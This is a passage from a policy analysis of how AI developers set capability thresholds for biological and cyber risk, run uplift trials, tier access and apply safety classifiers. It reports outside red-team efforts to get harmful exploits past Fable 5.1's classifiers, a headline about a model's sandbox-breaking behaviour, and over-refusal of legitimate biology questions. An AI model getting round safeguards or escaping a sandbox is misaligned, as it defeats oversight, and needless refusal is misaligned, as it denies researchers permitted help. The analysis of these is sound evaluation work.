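If a model raises the chance of success at each of the five easier steps to 0.9 but doesn't help with design, the overall chance rises to about 1.2%, 3.5 times what it was without the model. If the team instead recruited a specialist who raised the chance of success at the design step to 0.5, the overall chance would be 8.4%. In this invented case, the model provides a lot of uplift but is far from a substitute for the specialist.

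The CB-2 threshold also has a weakness, because a large improvement for a capable team can fall between it and CB-1. In the example, the team's chance of success more than triples, so the expected harm rises by the same factor if other things are equal, but the model doesn't cross CB-2. CB-1 doesn't clearly cover the case either, since it refers to people with basic technical backgrounds.

Anthropic had changed the wording of the threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the earlier definition as focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The finding about Mythos 5 would have come closer to meeting the earlier definition, at least if the uplift extended to new weapons and to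 teams with fewer resources. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, not a substantive revision.

The new wording is clearer, because evaluators can picture a model doing a specialist's job, whereas "significantly help" could mean almost anything. It also looks harder to meet. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the definition to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, but the company could have removed much of the doubt by publishing a verdict under both versions. Any developer that rewrites a threshold shortly before an important judgement should do the same.

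The verdict probably made less practical difference than the label suggests. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend the kind of protections it already uses to a wider set of biological uses, and The Indian Express reports that the company has already introduced stricter rules covering more biology questions for its newer models. The larger difference is in security against theft, where Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models above CB-2 well enough that theft by well-funded attackers is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. It doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

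### Developers as their own examiners

In each of these cases, the company that wants to release the model also writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has passed. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders makes the expert recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. He reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

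Much of the evidence is also secret. Anthropic withholds some of its cut-offs and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they are sensitive. Sensitivity is a good reason not to publish details of a weapon, but it is less obviously a reason to withhold a cut-off, and a reader who doesn't know the cut-off can't tell how close a model came to it.

Developers can reply that outsiders already do part of the work. In the 2025 trials, Deloitte graded the plans and two contractors supplied the participants. Anthropic also shares its full assessment with the outside groups that test its models. Outside grading makes a score harder to manipulate, but Anthropic still chose the cut-off and could decide what to do when the result was close to it.

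Anthropic's policy now also provides for public outside reviews of its periodic Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They get a nearly unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But a review is mandatory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk, so a doubtful decision about CB-2 doesn't trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review, and it would have been reasonable to request one for Mythos 5.

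Self-reporting has exposed at least one serious lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without biological classifiers for eleven months, and that the company downgraded its February verdict. Publishing this counts in Anthropic's favour, but anyone who relied on the February assessment was misinformed about the safeguards, and outsiders had little chance of discovering the problem.

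Another difficulty is that companies can use each other's releases to justify their own. When Google decides whether a model above a threshold is safe enough to release, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust when such an argument is a major factor in a decision.

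Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. It argues that no company can make the industry safe by itself, and that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to justify their systems and whether the justifications are adequate. In the meantime, flexible policies let companies correct bad thresholds, which is useful when the tests go out of date within months. But when a company changes a threshold, the public can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or making an excuse.

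### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives more detail. Signatories define risk levels in terms of a model's capabilities, explain why they consider a given level acceptable and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address regulatory obligations of this kind, and it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber-attacks.

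California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is much lower than the thousands of casualties OpenAI uses or the COVID-scale events in CB-2, so a developer may have to assess dangers that its own thresholds don't cover. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

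California's SB 53 also contains a version of the counterfactual test behind uplift. The law covers expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets a numerical limit on uplift or requires a trial with human participants, so developers can choose both the threshold and the kind of evidence they use to judge whether a model has reached it.

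## How thresholds shape who gets access

A developer can still release a model that has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold. The threshold mainly affects who can use the model and which safeguards apply to them. The table lists five tiers of access, from narrowest to widest. Its third column gives the evidence that would justify each step, which is often more than developers' policies require.

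| Tier | Who can use the model | Evidence that would justify the step | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and contractors | The model is unlikely to damage the company's systems, and thieves are unlikely to get it | Yes, unless someone steals the model |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | The partners' work is worth the risk of a leak or of misuse by an insider | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned |
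| Trusted access | Vetted biologists or defenders who apply | Uplift among trained people is tolerable given how well the vetting works | Yes, with the same limit |
| General access behind safety classifiers | Anyone | Little uplift remains with the safeguards on, even for persistent users | Yes, but users keep what they have learned |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Little uplift remains after someone removes the safeguards and retrains the model | No |

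The relevant evidence depends on who would have access. A trial with novices is relevant to general access but provides little evidence about trusted access, where most users are trained. Uplift trials also don't measure whether a company can protect its model from theft, the main way internal use could become irreversible.

Internal use needs a separate decision. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely in February 2026, it held, for the first time, a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems.

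Unlike an open-weight model, a model on a company's own servers can be withdrawn quickly, and not only by the company's choice. Announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that US export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

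Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview as a precaution because tests of the model alone showed that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The human trials in the model's card were all in biology, and Anthropic judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had the model. A footnote in the card confirms that the company's policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require the restriction.

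A human trial could have measured how much the model helped attackers, but not whether the partners would fix flaws faster than attackers found them, and the restriction was worthwhile only if they did. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives some evidence that they could. He says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with Claude models left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures, so Firefox still had flaws for a better model to find.

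The head start was short, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the card. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that riskier requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model. Partners received Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Open-weight models would also have limited the head start, since at AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

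### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic again released one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes, use Mythos 5.1 indirectly and cannot instruct it freely. This intermediate step is useful because it lets a developer offer a dangerous ability through a product that does only one defensive job.

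As a precaution, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same wider biology restrictions it had introduced with Mythos 5, although it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It assumes that the model can, because it had already assumed this of less capable ones.

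Anthropic repeated its crop-disease exercise with five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, and the results were mixed. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but none of them tried it without the model, and the exercise had no control arm.

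In a separate exercise, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it zero. MCNAIR objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. The objection is fair because the judgement of chemical and biological risks depends so heavily on opinion.

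The cybersecurity evidence came from tests of the model working alone. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit for an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so this success rate doesn't apply to attacks on ordinary users. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of the two cyber tiers in its compliance framework, which is separate from its main policy, and chose to add further safeguards anyway.

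Anthropic also writes that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, and may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable for that release, since the result would change little. But a developer that later wants to relax the safeguards may have stopped measuring how much the model helps people, which it would need to know to make that decision.

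### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical for cybersecurity. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI took its first steps in August as a precaution, and it based the later rating on what the model can do alone rather than on a human trial. If the underlying model is Critical, the case for general access depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a trial of how much the public version helps an attacker. The case for the small group's access depends instead on its members being trustworthy and their work being valuable.

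By 10 November, OpenAI had followed with a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

### Measuring uplift with and without safeguards

Developers need to know how much a model helps people when its safeguards are reduced, because someone could steal the model or defeat the safeguards. They also need to know how much it helps in the form the public will use, to judge how much risk the release itself adds.

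Suppose a share b of attackers gets past the safeguards and succeeds at the unrestricted rate, pᵤ. The others get help from a weaker fallback model and succeed at the rate p_f. The success rate with the deployed model is then

p = b × pᵤ + (1 − b) × p_f

In a hypothetical case, 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, 20% with the unrestricted model and 8% with the fallback model. The unrestricted model quadruples the success rate, an uplift of 4. If one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards and the rest use the fallback, 9.2% succeed, an uplift of about 1.8. Safeguards that nobody could get past would still leave an uplift of 1.6, because the fallback model also helps. This calculation understates the danger if the people who get past the safeguards are also the most likely to succeed.

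Developers therefore have to assess the fallback model too. Blocked cyber requests to Fable 5.1 usually go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked the cyber tests so consistently that the two models performed almost identically. Anthropic reports no separate results for Fable 5.1. The argument is sound for ordinary use, but it is based on a comparison of two models, not of people with and without a model. It also doesn't establish how much Opus 4.8 helps an attacker, or how much Fable 5.1 helps someone who gets past the classifiers.

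Two outside companies, Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan, tested whether they could get harmful help from Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours seeking exploits for publicly documented flaws. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone and four when it also used a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but nobody ran that comparison. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek useful answers to 100 harmful questions and got none. The true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%, and a determined group could spend far more than 74 hours looking for exploits.

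These tests measure how well the safeguards hold, but a human trial would still be needed to measure how much people gain. Several trials have used models with their normal safeguards, including RAND's early bioweapons trial, the 2026 trial of novices on biology questions, and the cyber trial with 157 people. But no published trial appears to have given the same model to comparable people with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's 2024 trial used GPT-4 both with and without safeguards, but the groups using each version weren't comparable. Amazon came closest to using a test of the deployed system in a decision when it repeated its radiological test after changing the model and its filter.

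Anthropic's published benchmarks have the same gap. On a test of scientific computing, the newer 5.2 model scored 74.6% with the public version's safeguards and 75.3% without them. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards matter most, Anthropic gives only the scores without safeguards.

Cost may be one reason for the missing trials. In the invented case above, a trial would need about 75 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the unrestricted effect (5% against 20%), and about 590 per arm for the same chance of detecting the deployed effect (5% against 9.2%). It would be cheaper to record how often people with the public version get a correct answer to each step of a harmless stand-in task, since most of them would get at least some answers.

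### Legitimate questions refused

Safeguards also stop people with legitimate questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it did not have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. It judged that waiting for a better classifier would delay the model for everybody by weeks or months.

Even a fairly accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests, because malicious ones are so rare. If one biology request in 100,000 were malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate ones would block about 5,050 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Reducing the wrongful blocks by 85% would lower that to about 760.

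In August, Anthropic reported that an updated classifier had cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. The classifier still blocked professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Much of this work is hard to distinguish from misuse. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

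Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, cut biology blocks by about another 40%. If Fable 5.1 started from August's improved level, blocks are now about 9% of the number at Fable 5's launch. These relative figures don't show what share of legitimate questions the model still refuses. Blocks would also fall if frustrated biologists stopped asking questions.

Two researchers describe that frustration in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). In September, they asked several models to research a method that uses a soap-like substance to remove human cells from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The refusal cost two cents, and one of the best answers from another model cost five. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Two of the open-weight models scored higher than Opus 5 on one of their settings.

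This was only one question, and one of the researchers graded the answers, apparently knowing which model had written each, so it doesn't show that open-weight models match Claude on dangerous tasks. But it does show that a refusal can send a legitimate user to another model without keeping the information from anyone else. A developer could check for this by asking the best open-weight models a sample of its blocked questions. If they answer a certain kind of question well, blocking that kind adds very little protection.

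### Trusted access

Developers' main answer to over-refusal is to give vetted people a less restricted model. In June, Anthropic planned to offer some biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber restrictions, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Separating the fields makes sense, because a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking. The Life Sciences Verification Program, introduced in September, is more cautious. It gives professionals access to several Claude models with biology safeguards that are loosened but not removed.

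OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April. In May it started the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which sponsors vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness and extends access to government partners, according to Hindustan Times.

Much of the protection from restricting access comes from admitting fewer people. If one user in a million intends harm, a public model with ten million users has ten harmful users, while a programme with 10,000 members has 0.01 on average, even if its vetting catches nobody. The programme's real figure would be higher, because people who want the unrestricted model to cause harm have a strong reason to apply. Those with suitable credentials may also be the most capable of causing it.

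Vetting can confirm a person's identity and employer, but it is less good at revealing their intentions. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Developers are setting up access programmes without a laboratory trial with experts, which would show how much is at risk when vetting fails.

Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Some companies don't want an outsider to hold their secrets, so Anthropic is developing a system to run the checks on data that customers store themselves. Until it is ready, some members of the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic retaining any of their data. This limits later investigation of people who have some of the strongest cyber tools.

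### Open weights

Because a developer can't undo an open-weight release, it has to estimate beforehand what a determined attacker could turn the model into.

In 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to estimate their worst-case risks and published the results as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The company further trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High capability level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was openly available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

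This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it accounts for changes an attacker might make. But the conclusion still depends on o3 being safe enough to release openly. OpenAI kept o3 on its own servers, where it could add safeguards, and o3 had outscored most virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI also did not base its rating of o3 on a large laboratory trial.

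Active Site's later null result was somewhat reassuring on this point. If gpt-oss is weaker than the models in that trial even after retraining, it probably would not have produced a large gain there either, though the trial didn't include experts or cover chemistry.

A worst-case estimate can also become too low after release. Attackers may later have better training methods, better tools for connecting the model to other software, or a second model that makes up for the first model's weaknesses. OpenAI could repeat the study with newer methods to check whether its estimate was still accurate, but it could no longer withdraw the model if the estimate was too low.

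The comparison with existing open-weight models also uses a baseline that rises as better models are released, so a large total increase over several releases can go unnoticed. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with the best open-weight model from an earlier year.

### Access since October 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). The release widened access in several ways. One was that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security. Both can be true if the classifier has become more accurate. To confirm this, Anthropic would need to publish how many harmful requests each version missed.

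Anthropic has also expanded its Cyber Verification Program, so security teams can now apply to use advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.2 and on cheaper models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mediasat notes that Mythos 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. The difference between public and restricted access therefore now depends less on which model a person uses than on which safeguards Anthropic applies to that person. A capability threshold tied to a model's name would not account for this, because Opus 5.5 with reduced safeguards belongs in the same tier as Mythos 5.2.

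Governments are also becoming involved in who gets access. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, set up in autumn 2026 and part of a £165 million national programme, works to prevent misuse and aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and is looking to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised scientific models.

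The lab could supply some of the missing evidence. With access to the companies' models, it could give one group of biologists a model with its safeguards and a comparable group the same model without them, and publish both results. It could also test experts in a laboratory, which would help developers decide how much to trust a vetting programme. But OpenAI and Anthropic could provide up to two-thirds of the lab's funding, so to make its findings credible, it should register its trials in advance and keep the right to publish results its funders dislike.
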